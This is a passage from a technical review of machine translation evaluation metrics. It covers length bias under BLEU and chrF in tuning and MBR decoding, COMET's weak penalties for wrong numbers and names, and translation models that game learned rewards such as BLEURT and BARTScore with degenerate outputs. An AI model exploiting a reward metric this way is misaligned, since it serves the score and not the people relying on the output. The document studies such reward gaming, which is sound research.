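Translations also became shorter when Nakov and colleagues used sentence-level BLEU+1 in another tuning method, MIRA. Its length ratios fell from 0.998–1.006 to 0.974–0.986. PRO did raise sentence scores. On the first set of TED talks, its translations averaged 32.03 in sentence-level BLEU, compared with 31.50 after tuning on the pooled score, although their BLEU over the whole set was slightly lower (26.96 compared with 27.06).

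Adding one to the reference length goes further than its rationale supports, because smoothed precision adds an imaginary word to the output as well as to the reference. Adding one to both lengths would weaken the brevity penalty in the example, from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding it only to the reference strengthens the penalty. The fix therefore works partly by creating a new incentive for longer translations. The study measured only BLEU and length, so it doesn't establish whether readers would have preferred those translations.

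### When tuning made outputs longer

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, next tried tuning on only the longer half of their sentences, because adding one to the counts matters less when the counts are large. This lowered the test-set score by about three BLEU points. After the first round of tuning, the worse translation in each training pair averaged 44.6 words. By the third round it averaged 261 words, compared with 53 for the references, and was an incoherent string of fragments.

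These very long outputs came to dominate training because of how PRO chose its examples, not because they scored well. They scored about 2 out of 100 on BLEU+1. PRO kept the 50 pairs per sentence with the largest difference in score, so once the system had overshot and produced a few very long outputs, those filled the training pairs. PRO also kept candidates from all earlier rounds, so the long outputs remained available for selection. The classifier then had only good translations and gibberish to compare, and learned little about telling good translations from slightly better ones. MIRA did not have this problem when given the same BLEU+1 score. Rejecting pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words raised PRO's test score from 44.70 to 48.09.

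The effect on length also depends on how long the outputs were to begin with. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained Japanese–English neural models by minimum risk training (MRT) with the loss 1 − BLEU+1. Outputs from single models grew from between 88.5% and 92.1% of the reference length after ordinary training to between 97.3% and 99.2% after MRT. They had started so far below the reference length that the brevity penalty outweighed any gain in precision from staying short.

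Much of the BLEU improvement from MRT came from length alone. Averaged over the seven single models, MRT added 2.6 BLEU, while a fixed bonus for each word during decoding added 1.6 without further training. Human judges also compared both approaches with a phrase-based baseline, on a scale from −100 to 100. Four combined MRT models scored 48.25, and six combined ordinary models with the word bonus scored 47.50.

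### Length in minimum-Bayes-risk decoding

MBR decoding leaves the model unchanged, so the metric's effect on length is easier to see. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) drew 100 samples per sentence and selected among them with different lexical metrics. The table gives the average number of tokens per translation.

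| | Azerbaijani–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 15.54 | 20.19 |
| Single random sample | 15.15 | 19.99 |
| Beam search with length correction | 14.45 | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 14.45 | 19.59 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 0.5 | 12.99 | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 1 | 14.16 | 19.40 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 2 | 15.88 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 3 | 16.92 | 21.93 |

Random samples were nearly as long as the references, so the differences in length come from the selection. Changing β alone moved the Azerbaijani–English output from 84% to 109% of the reference length. On Belarusian–Russian, where references averaged only 8.41 tokens, the range was much narrower, from 8.08 to 8.45 tokens.

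The effect follows from averaging the metric over pseudo-references of different lengths. For an output with *c* n-grams, a pseudo-reference with *r* and *m* matches between them, the chrF formula becomes

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{c+\beta^2 r}$$

Suppose three samples have 8, 10 and 12 words, and each longer one contains all the words of the shorter ones. If we count words instead of characters for simplicity and use all three samples as pseudo-references, their average scores with β = 2 are 0.85, 0.94 and 0.96, so the longest scores highest. With β = 0.5 the averages are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.86, so the shortest scores highest. When the right length is uncertain, β = 2 penalizes a missing word more than an extra one, and β = 0.5 does the opposite.

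Real samples also differ in which extra words they contain. If an additional n-gram has a probability *q* of matching, it raises the expected score only when

$$q>\frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

At a score of 0.6, the threshold is 0.12 for β = 2, 0.30 for β = 1 and 0.48 for β = 0.5. Adding a phrase that occurs in one in five samples therefore raises the score for β = 2 but lowers it for the other two values. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) describes a faster version of MBR decoding that uses such frequencies directly. It averages the n-gram counts of all pseudo-references and compares each candidate with the average.

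Rare words are also at a disadvantage because few other samples contain them. Müller and Sennrich found that MBR decoding overused common tokens and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did.

They tried to remove the length bias by scoring each pair of samples in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. Swapping the two texts swaps precision and recall, so the harmonic mean of the two chrF scores equals chrF with β = 1, whatever the original β. The outputs therefore had the same average length as with β = 1, which for Azerbaijani–English was still 9% shorter than the references. Weighting precision and recall equally doesn't guarantee the right length, because a word that appears in only a few samples still doesn't reach the threshold.

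The automatic scores don't show which of these lengths was best, because the outputs that scored highest on each evaluation metric were those selected with a closely related metric. The study had no human ratings.

### Copies and hallucinations among the samples

MBR decoding also avoids some serious errors by favoring outputs that resemble the other samples. Müller and Sennrich added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search returned a copy for around half of the test sentences, while MBR decoding did so for fewer than 10%. With 5% to 25% copies in the Arabic–German training data, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search. A copy can be the most probable single output and still have little in common with the other samples, so its average score against them is low.

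This protection depends on how common the error is in the pool. Copies can win without being a majority, because they match each other exactly while good translations match only in part. If good translations score 0.5 against each other and 0.1 against a copy, a copy wins once copies make up about 31% of the samples.

Müller and Sennrich also took models trained on medical text and tested them in other domains, where Wang and Sennrich had found fewer hallucinations after MRT. MBR decoding also reduced hallucinations, and it scored higher in chrF than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. But Müller and Sennrich counted a translation as a hallucination only if it scored below 0.01 in chrF against the reference. Two unrelated English sentences usually share enough letters to score higher than that, so they probably missed many fluent hallucinations like those Wang and Sennrich's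 annotators had marked.

### Rewards that control length

Developers still train on lexical metrics, often in combination. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a reward that averages BLEU with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts single words and word pairs, and a later one that averages chrF++ with MetricX. Averaging BLEU with a recall-weighted metric should offset some of the pressure on length, but studies comparing the two metrics as rewards report mainly scores, not length. Dong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize*, trained a speech translation model on each metric and found that neither was consistently better. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, had models translate English into another language and back, and rewarded similarity to the original sentence. The forward translations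 improved by 2.47 points with a chrF++ reward and 1.60 with a BLEU reward, but both gains were measured in chrF++, the same metric used as the first reward.

A more direct remedy is to add a term that penalizes outputs for being too long or too short. *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization* (2018) calculates an expected length from the source. If English translations have 1.2 words for each Chinese word, a ten-word Chinese sentence should give 12 English words. The term is 1 for an output of that length, 0.5 for one of six words and 0.12 for one of 100 words.

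Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, needed such a term because they replaced BLEU with a measure of similar meaning. Their measure, SIM, averages the vectors of all word pieces in a sentence and compares the average with that of the reference. Trained on SIM alone, models produced long sentences, often with repeated words. The averaging makes this possible: a sentence printed twice has the same average vector as the sentence printed once. A penalty on outputs longer than the reference led to short ones instead. The final reward, SimiLe, penalizes any difference between the output length |*h*| and the reference length |*r*|:

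$$\text{SimiLe}=\Big(e^{\,1-\max(|r|,|h|)/\min(|r|,|h|)}\Big)^{0.25}\cdot\text{SIM}$$

The exponent makes the penalty mild. Against a nine-word reference, a six-word output keeps 88% of its SIM score and an 18-word output keeps 78%. Learned rewards can also be biased by length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that quality estimation metrics score long translations too low.

Wieting and colleagues trained models to translate from four languages into English, combining minimum risk training (MRT) with the ordinary objective. Translators then rated 200 output sentences per language, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well they conveyed the reference's information.

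| Average human rating | Ordinary training | MRT on BLEU | MRT on SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German–English | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian–English | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish–English | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score for every language, but the average human rating fell for three of the four. SimiLe had the highest rating for those three, although its advantage over ordinary training was statistically significant only for Russian. All the systems were weak. A rating of 1 meant that a translation had the right topic but the wrong meaning.

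For Turkish, the SimiLe model had the best automatic scores and the worst human ratings. BLEU rose from 14.47 with ordinary training to 15.47 with SimiLe, and SIM rose from 65.97 to 67.76, while the human rating fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Wieting and colleagues found that this model often produced repeated text, and suggested that SimiLe may need a better starting model.

The length penalty can't prevent repetition when repeated words replace missing ones. In one example, the reference was "We are talking about the 21st century: servants" and the SimiLe model produced "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants". The output is only one word longer than the reference, so the penalty lowers its score by about 3%.

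## Decoding with COMET: wrong numbers and names

BLEU and chrF mainly affect the length of translations. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET, a learned metric, to choose among many sampled translations and then checked the chosen ones for errors. These had wrong numbers and altered names more often than translations chosen with BLEU or chrF++.

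### What COMET selected

The researchers trained one German–English and one English–German model on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 100 random samples from the model, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references. They ran minimum-Bayes-risk (MBR) decoding with four utility metrics: BLEU, chrF++, COMET-20 (trained on DA scores) and COMET-21 (trained to predict MQM scores). COMET's language model processes each sentence separately, so it ran only once per sample, and only the small scoring network ran on all 10,000 pairs of candidates and pseudo-references.

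One German sentence, "Schon drei Jahre nach der Gründung verließ Green die Band 1970", means that Green left the band in 1970, three years after it formed. MBR decoding with chrF++ selected "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970", which is clumsy but correct. With COMET, it selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". In another sentence, the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, became "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such cases in which most of the 100 samples had the right number or name.

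To see how common this was, they automatically extracted the numbers in each translation and compared them with those in the source. The F1 score in the table combines the share of source numbers that appear in the translation with the share of translation numbers that appear in the source. They compared people's names with those in a human reference translation rather than the source, because the name-recognition programs for German and English differ.

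| F1 score (%) | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET-20 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET-21 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

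Even human translations score below 100, because the program counts "fifteen" for "15" or "15:00" for "3 pm" as a mistake. The researchers therefore checked by hand every number the program flagged in the MBR outputs. False alarms made up about 3% of all numbers with every metric. Genuine errors made up 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with COMET-20 and 16.6% with COMET-21.

The evidence on names is weaker. The study did no such manual check for names, and on German–English COMET-20 did about as well as BLEU. Some of the errors come from random sampling rather than the metric, since beam search did better on numbers than MBR decoding with any of the four metrics. COMET's own contribution is the difference in errors between MBR decoding with COMET and with BLEU or chrF++. The study had no human ratings of overall quality, so the translations chosen with COMET may still have been better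 in other respects.

### The cost of a wrong digit

Amrhein and Sennrich next measured how much COMET-20 penalizes each kind of error. They used the human reference as a candidate and averaged its scores against the 100 samples. Then they changed one detail and scored it again. They added, deleted or replaced one digit of a number, or replaced the whole number. They made the same changes to the letters of names and ordinary nouns. As controls, they scored an untranslated copy of the source and a random sentence unrelated to it.

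| Average fall in COMET-20 score | Against 100 samples | Against two human references |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Changed name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Changed noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| Copied source, German–English | 0.593 | 0.472 |
| Copied source, English–German | 1.449 | 1.350 |
| Unrelated sentence, German–English | 1.277 | 1.907 |
| Unrelated sentence, English–German | 1.560 | 2.055 |

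In the first column, changing a noun lowered the score about six times as much as changing a number. Part of this gap could be reasonable, because one wrong letter makes a noun an obvious misspelling, while one wrong digit produces another normal-looking number. But the gap was just as wide when a whole word was replaced, which creates no misspelling. On German–English, a different noun lowered the score by 0.320 and a different number by 0.064.

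The controls show that COMET-20 penalizes gross errors heavily, and so does its successor, COMET-22. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22 gave fluent German sentences unrelated to the source an average score of 0.373, only slightly more than it gave empty lines.

Another control was a second human translation of each sentence. Its mean score was almost the same as the reference's, but on individual sentences the two scores differed by 0.111 on average. Replacing one digit lowered the score by only 0.024 on German–English and 0.011 on English–German. Getting a year wrong thus typically changes the score far less than switching to another correct translation.

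This explains why an earlier test missed the problem. The organizers of the WMT 2021 metrics task swapped numbers in human translations, and COMET mostly preferred the correct versions. Those pairs differed only in the number, so even a tiny penalty was enough to rank them correctly. In MBR decoding, the penalty has to outweigh every other difference between two candidates.

BLEU, by contrast, penalizes changed numbers and names more than changed nouns. On its scale of 0 to 100, changing a number lowered the score by 1.69 points, a name by 1.70 and a noun by 1.05. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that this is because a noun often has several possible translations. If the noun used occurs in few of the samples, it matches little to begin with, so changing it lowers the score only slightly. The correct year usually has only one form. With chrF++, changing a name lowered the score most (2.31), while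 changing a number (1.32) lowered it slightly less than changing a noun (1.41), probably because numbers are short and affect fewer character sequences.

The following illustrative example uses the measured German–English penalties for a replaced digit and a replaced noun, and assumes that the penalty for a clumsy noun is a quarter of that for a wrong one.

| Candidate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
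| Three years after its formation, Green left the band in 1970. | none | 0.600 |
| Three years after its formation, Green left the band in 1980. | 0.024 | 0.576 |
| Three years after its installation, Green left the band in 1970. | 0.080 | 0.520 |

If the model doesn't sample the first sentence, decoding selects the one with the wrong year. The sentence with the clumsy noun would score lower even if that noun reduced the COMET score by only a tenth as much as a wrong noun would.

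The same figures allow a rough estimate of how often an error found in a minority of samples can end up in the output. An average difference of 0.111 between two correct translations corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 for each, if the scores are normally distributed. Suppose 10 of 100 samples have one wrong digit and are otherwise as good as the rest. One of those ten will score highest for about 6% of sentences, compared with 10% if the metric ignored the digit completely. If the penalty were as large as the one for a wrong noun, one of them would almost never score highest. Random samples vary more in quality than human translations do, so the small penalty for a digit matters even less.

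### Human references instead of samples

One objection is that COMET was trained with human references, whereas MBR decoding uses it to compare each candidate with random samples, many of them poor. A wrong digit might go undetected among the other discrepancies.

Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by repeating the sensitivity analysis with two human translations in place of the samples. This time they made the changes in beam search outputs. All three penalties rose (right-hand column of the penalty table), but the penalty for a changed noun was still about five times that for a changed number. COMET-20 therefore penalizes wrong numbers too little even when it has good references.

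They also picked the one of the 100 samples that scored best against the two human translations. With COMET-20, the F1 score for numbers barely changed, going from 90.3 to 90.8 on German–English and from 89.1 to 88.8 on English–German. With COMET-21, it rose sharply, from 82.4 to 91.4 on German–English and from 77.1 to 86.0 on English–German. Poor pseudo-references therefore cause much of COMET-21's very high error rate, but not COMET-20's errors.

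With human references, both versions of COMET matched BLEU on German–English numbers, where BLEU scored 90.8 and chrF++ 91.9. On English–German numbers, they remained clearly behind BLEU (92.1) and chrF++ (93.6). Reinforcement learning usually scores outputs against human references, so this second experiment is a better guide to which errors a system trained on COMET might make without being penalized.

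### Retraining on artificial errors

COMET may underrate these errors because they were rare in the translations it was trained on. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET-20 on some 640,000 human-rated translations plus about 61,000 artificial examples. To make each example, they took a German–English or English–German system output that contained a number or a name, made one random change of the kinds described above, and lowered the human rating by a fixed amount. The ratings were standardized, so a reduction of 0.8 means 0.8 standard deviations.

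| Reduction in rating | Changed number | Changed name | Changed noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMET-20 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

With the largest reduction, the penalty for a changed number grew about tenfold and exceeded the penalty for a changed noun. The penalty for replacing a single digit was still smaller than that for replacing a letter in a noun (0.305 compared with 0.394 on German–English). The training also more than doubled the penalty for replacing a whole name, an error it had not included, in both translation directions.

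The metric's correlation with human ratings of whole systems changed by only 0.006 on average. Metrics are usually validated by this correlation, which would hardly have distinguished the original from a version ten times as sensitive to wrong numbers.

The translations improved much less than one would expect from the penalties. Retraining the metric raised the F1 of MBR decoding for numbers from 90.3 to 92.7 on German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 on English–German. For names, F1 rose from 65.3 to 66.5 on German–English and from 54.2 to 60.5 on English–German. In all four cases, beam search still scored higher, as did MBR decoding with at least one of BLEU and chrF++. The gains were small possibly because each artificial example contained a single error added to an ordinary system output, whereas a random sample with a wrong number often differs from the other samples in many ways.

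Amrhein and Sennrich tried artificial data in shares from 10% to 100% of the training set, and the gap between nouns and the other two categories was smallest at 10%. Larger shares left the model fewer correct numbers to compare with the wrong ones.

They suspect the cause lies in XLM-R, the pretrained language model inside COMET, which may represent different numbers so similarly that later training can't easily separate them. *The Inside Story* (2023) suggests that COMET's architecture is a cause. COMET encodes each sentence separately, so it never directly compares a number in the translation with its counterpart in the reference during encoding. UniTE, a metric that reads the texts together, allows such comparisons, and the study could more easily trace its scores to wrong numbers and names. If this explanation is right, the separate encoding that makes MBR decoding with COMET practical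 also makes the metric less sensitive to wrong numbers and names.

In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) tried a similar repair but made artificial errors a larger share of the training data, 40%. They tested the retrained metric on DEMETR, a collection of English translations, each paired with a copy containing one inserted error from among 35 kinds. The metric ranked the original translation above the damaged copy in 93.7% of cases, the same as before retraining.

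Information about matching words helped more. In the most successful version, a program aligned the translation with the reference and marked whether each word piece matched. Giving COMET these marks as additional input raised accuracy to 96.2%. Simply taking a weighted average of COMET, BLEU and chrF gave 95.1%. BLEU alone reached only 78.5%, so lexical metrics can supplement COMET here but not replace it. These figures cover all 35 kinds of error, and numbers and names may have improved by more or less than the average.

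### Newer versions of COMET and MetricX

Amrhein and Sennrich studied one family of metrics, one language pair and translation models that were modest by 2022 standards. They also noticed some translations with reversed meanings and some nonsensical German compounds, but did not count them. Later studies cover more languages and newer metrics, but they use the metrics to score prepared texts instead of for decoding. They therefore measure the metrics' weakness, but not how many errors would reach a translation.

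The most favorable results come from the developers of xCOMET, a newer metric that also marks the errors it detects and was trained partly on artificial bad translations. In *xCOMET* (2023), they changed numbers and names in English translations from Chinese and Hebrew in which the metric had found no errors. The largest model missed 2.9% of the changed numbers in translations from Chinese and none in those from Hebrew, and about 7% of the changed names in both. The median score fell by around 20 points out of 100. This is a clear advance on COMET-20, but as in the WMT 2021 test, the translations had no errors other than the inserted one.

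*ACES* (2022) introduced a harder test with three levels of difficulty. In one example, the source lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album, and the wrong translation replaces Madonna with "Garza". At the easiest level, the correct and wrong translations are otherwise identical. At the hardest, the correct translation is a free paraphrase, "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though", while the wrong one copies the reference except for the name. To score the correct translation higher, the metric has to give more weight to the wrong name than to all the words that match the reference.

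Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, ran this test on metrics submitted to WMT in 2022 and 2023. From the easiest to the hardest level, the average result of learned reference-based metrics fell steeply, while that of quality estimation metrics fell much less. For individual metrics, they report results for a broader group of about 10,000 examples, which also includes wrong dates, wrong units and nonsense words. Converted into percentages, these are:

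| Metric | Correct translation scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% |
| chrF | 43% |
| COMET-20 | 51% |
| COMET-22 | 56% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 77% |
| MetricX-23 with reference | 83% |
| MetricX-23 without reference | 80% |

COMET-20 did no better than guessing. xCOMET and MetricX did much better, but still scored the wrong translation at least as high as the correct one in roughly a fifth of cases. The figure for COMET-22 is uncertain, because the 2022 round of the same test gave 73%.

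BLEU came last in this test, although MBR decoding with BLEU had produced the fewest wrong numbers. The ACES examples often pair a correct paraphrase with a copy of the single reference that contains an error, and BLEU scores the copy higher. MBR decoding uses 100 pseudo-references with varied wording, and the correct number may be one of the few things most of them share.

Pseudo-references can also contain wrong names, so it matters how a metric responds to an error in the reference. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) replaced names in the references without changing the translations, for English into German, Chinese and Korean. xCOMET-XXL scored the translation higher with the corrupted reference than with the correct one in 27% of cases, and MetricX-24 did so in 23%. They conclude that no metric detects such errors, but their chrF results raise doubts about the test. Replacing a name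 in the reference should normally lower a translation's chrF score, yet the score rose by 43 points on average. The corrupted references must therefore have differed from the correct ones in more than their names, and the xCOMET and MetricX figures may partly reflect those other differences.

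## Training on BLEURT: one output that scores well against any reference

Unlike MBR decoding, training on a metric can move a model's outputs far from the translations the metric's developers tested it on. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English–German model on BLEURT until it translated hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same praise of a hotel. These outputs received higher BLEURT scores than the model's earlier translations.

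### Seven rewards in six directions

The researchers trained models to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs per language. They first trained each model to make the references probable, then used minimum risk training (MRT), with the 12 best translations from beam search as the candidates for each sentence. They repeated this second stage with a different metric each time and kept the version of the model that scored highest on that metric. On English–German, the second stage took at most 5,750 steps, compared with 163,000 for the first.

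The rewards included BLEU, BLEURT-20, a version of COMET trained on MQM scores, and UniTE with and without the source text. The other two, BERTScore and BARTScore, are not trained on human ratings. BERTScore matches the vector of each word in the output with the most similar vector in the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given the other. During each run, the researchers also tracked the metrics they were not rewarding.

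### Praise for a hotel

On English–German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero. The model produced the same output for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and the same output with one letter capitalized for another 386. This output describes a hotel's location as excellent and its staff as obliging, then repeats both points in slightly different words. It contains the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

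Yan and colleagues scored this text against unrelated references. It received 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." BLEURT's developers at Google Research say scores run roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for a perfect translation. None of these references is a German sentence, so BLEURT might have failed only because the input was unusual. The 15% rise is stronger evidence because it was measured against the real German references in the test set.

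The outputs also lost nearly all their variety. The entropy of their sentence frequencies was 6.58 bits, about the same as for 96 equally frequent sentences. The references had 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically all of them were different.

The next table shows all six directions, with the BLEU scores after MRT calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| | Change in BLEURT after training on it | BLEU before MRT | BLEU after training on BLEURT | BLEU after training on COMET |
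|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | 28.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | 37.2 | 1.2 | 35.0 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | 28.7 | 14.0 | 25.2 |
| German–English | +0.4% | 31.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | 45.4 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | 38.1 | 36.7 | 37.1 |

BLEU collapsed or halved only in translation out of English. BLEURT is usually validated by its correlation with human ratings. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the documentation of its released versions, lists BLEURT-20's sentence-level correlation as 0.520 for translation out of English and 0.228 for translation into English. Correlations for different languages are not strictly comparable, but anyone relying on these would have expected more trouble in translation into English.

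Yan and colleagues do not trace how the model arrived at the hotel text, but the process plausibly started with the hotel reviews in its training data. Praise of a hotel was a legitimate candidate translation for those sentences, and MRT could reinforce whichever wording BLEURT overrated most. Because the model uses the same weights to translate every sentence, the wording could then spread to other sources. Once all 12 candidates for a sentence praise the hotel, MRT has no real translation left to reinforce.

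### "Mallorca!"

Training on BARTScore caused a collapse in five of the six translation directions, all except Finnish–English. On German–English, BLEU fell from 31.4 to 0.1. The model's most common output, given for 141 test sentences, was the word "Mallorca!" repeated. The second most common, given for 137, was a shorter string of the same word.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to BARTScore rewarding text that is easy for a language model to generate, and repetition is very easy to generate. If BART gives the first "Mallorca!" a probability of 0.001 and each of 14 repeats a probability of 0.95, the average log-probability is −0.51. That is better than the −0.92 for a sensible translation whose words each have a probability of 0.4.

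For translation into English, the researchers had combined the probability of the output given the reference with the probability of the reference given the output. When they rewarded only the second, the model learned to add a fixed string of words after a correct translation without losing any score. This also fits their explanation, since the second probability depends on whether the output helps to predict the reference and not directly on what else the output contains. For translation out of English, BARTScore used the source instead of a reference, so the collapses there are weak evidence about reference-based scoring.

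### Stable training on COMET and UniTE

Training on COMET or UniTE caused no such collapse, but BLEU fell in every translation direction. On English–German, COMET rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 4.2 points. Training on the two versions of UniTE lowered BLEU by 9.0 and 11.1 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models moved towards translations that were close to the reference in meaning but used different words, though they had no human ratings to confirm this. COMET and BLEU diverge in a similar way when language models are trained on COMET.

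Training on BLEU itself brought almost no improvement. The largest gain was about 0.3 points, on German–English, and English–German and English–Chinese did not improve. The researchers had already used BLEU to choose the best version of each model from the first stage, which left little to gain.

They conclude that COMET and UniTE may be more robust than BLEURT, but stable training doesn't prove that a metric has no universal translation. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched for one directly in COMET-22 and found a meaningless text for English–Japanese and another for English–German. Each scored higher on average than the individual translations from the translation system M2M100. A translation model would hardly ever generate such a jumble of characters, so MRT has little chance of reinforcing it. The hotel text was more dangerous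 in training because the model could reach it from ordinary German.

Later work also found that training with a metric from the COMET family was stable. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) reports that rewarding whole English–German translations with xCOMET left BLEU at 43.1, while BLEURT rose from 76.4 to 76.7.

### How BLEURT could acquire this fault

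Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the German–English training data, several of them containing the sentence "The room was clean and comfortable." A translation model can easily produce such frequent sentences whatever the source sentence, which helps explain how the model arrived at this text. To explain why BLEURT scored it so highly, they point to BLEURT's own training data, which partly comes from the same family of corpora.

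The evidence that hotel reviews played a role is circumstantial, because the researchers did not retrain the model without them. The German–English model did not collapse even though it used the same corpus, and the English–Chinese model collapsed on a different one. The reviews therefore probably explain the subject of the text better than they explain the collapse.

BLEURT's training data suggests another cause. *BLEURT Checkpoints* lists about 430,000 human-rated pairs from WMT and 160,000 artificial ones. Each artificial pair contains either a copy of the reference, as an example of a perfect translation, or random tokens, as an example of a catastrophic one. Neither kind includes fluent text on the wrong subject, which must also be rare among the WMT translations.

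BLEURT does not overrate all such text, however. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), the collection that Glushkova and colleagues later used, included unrelated English sentences as a control, and BLEURT-20 scored the real translation higher than these every time. BLEURT must therefore overrate only particular texts, or text in other languages, which a fixed test can easily miss.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways a learned reward can acquire such faults: annotators make a systematic mistake, a harmless feature happens to correlate with good ratings, or the training data contains no examples of some kind of output.

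They demonstrated the effect of annotation mistakes with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a classifier on a million grids, 500 of which were invalid but labeled valid. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids. When they used it as a reward for a model that completes grids, about 85% of the completions soon ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained in the ordinary way, on the examples labeled valid, had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

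A coincidence in the ratings caused a similar failure in Chinese–English translation. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on MQM annotations to predict whether each token was free of errors. Annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct, so an ellipsis received close to the maximum reward in any context. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the translation model overused "conduct", a word that made up only 0.01% of the annotated tokens, and wrote that countries had "been able to conduct the evidence". BLEU never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 before training.

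One experiment used BLEURT-20-D3, a much smaller version of BLEURT-20, as the reward for German–English TED talks to show the effect of gaps in BLEURT's training data. Only 0.02% of the translations in that data consisted of more than 40% repeated three-word sequences, and 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. On very long sources, the metric scored highly repetitive translations slightly higher on average (42.7) than translations with little repetition (42.3). During training, BLEURT rose from 63.9 to 65.5 on the whole test set, while the translations of long sources became more and more repetitive.

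The hotel text fits this last pattern best, but nobody has examined BLEURT-20's training data closely enough to rule out a coincidence in the ratings, such as high scores for certain German words.

### Training on BLEURT without a collapse

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) also trained on BLEURT, two years before Yan and colleagues, and reported better translations in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. They translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, and used BLEURT-Base, an older, English-only version.

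They replaced MRT with a method that needs less memory. For each sentence, beam search produces ten candidates, and training uses only the one with the highest reward, $y^+$, and the one with the lowest, $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\alpha\,[R(y^+)-R(y^-)]-s(y^+)+s(y^-)\big)$$

Here *s* is the translation model's score for a candidate and *R* is the reward. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the candidate with the higher reward above the other by a margin proportional to the difference in reward. That pair then no longer affects the weights.

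For three of the languages, crowd workers compared the new translations with those from before this training. They judged adequacy (how well the meaning matched), fluency and coverage (whether anything was missing), mainly by comparing the translations with the reference. Three workers judged each of 50 sentences per language, and the table gives the majority votes. The remaining votes were ties.

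| Into English from | BLEURT | BLEU | Adequacy: better / worse | Coverage: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 → 0.195 | 30.21 → 28.94 | 21% / 19% | 23% / 12% |
| Russian | 0.086 → 0.155 | 34.20 → 33.07 | 26% / 19% | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese | 0.154 → 0.202 | 28.81 → 20.75 | 26% / 29% | 22% / 20% |
| Romanian | 0.069 → 0.077 | 34.11 → 34.17 | – | – |

Shu and colleagues describe the BLEURT gains as large, up to 80% for Russian. But this version of BLEURT has no fixed range, and a small gain is a large percentage of a score near zero. The scores of individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, so even the Russian gain is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

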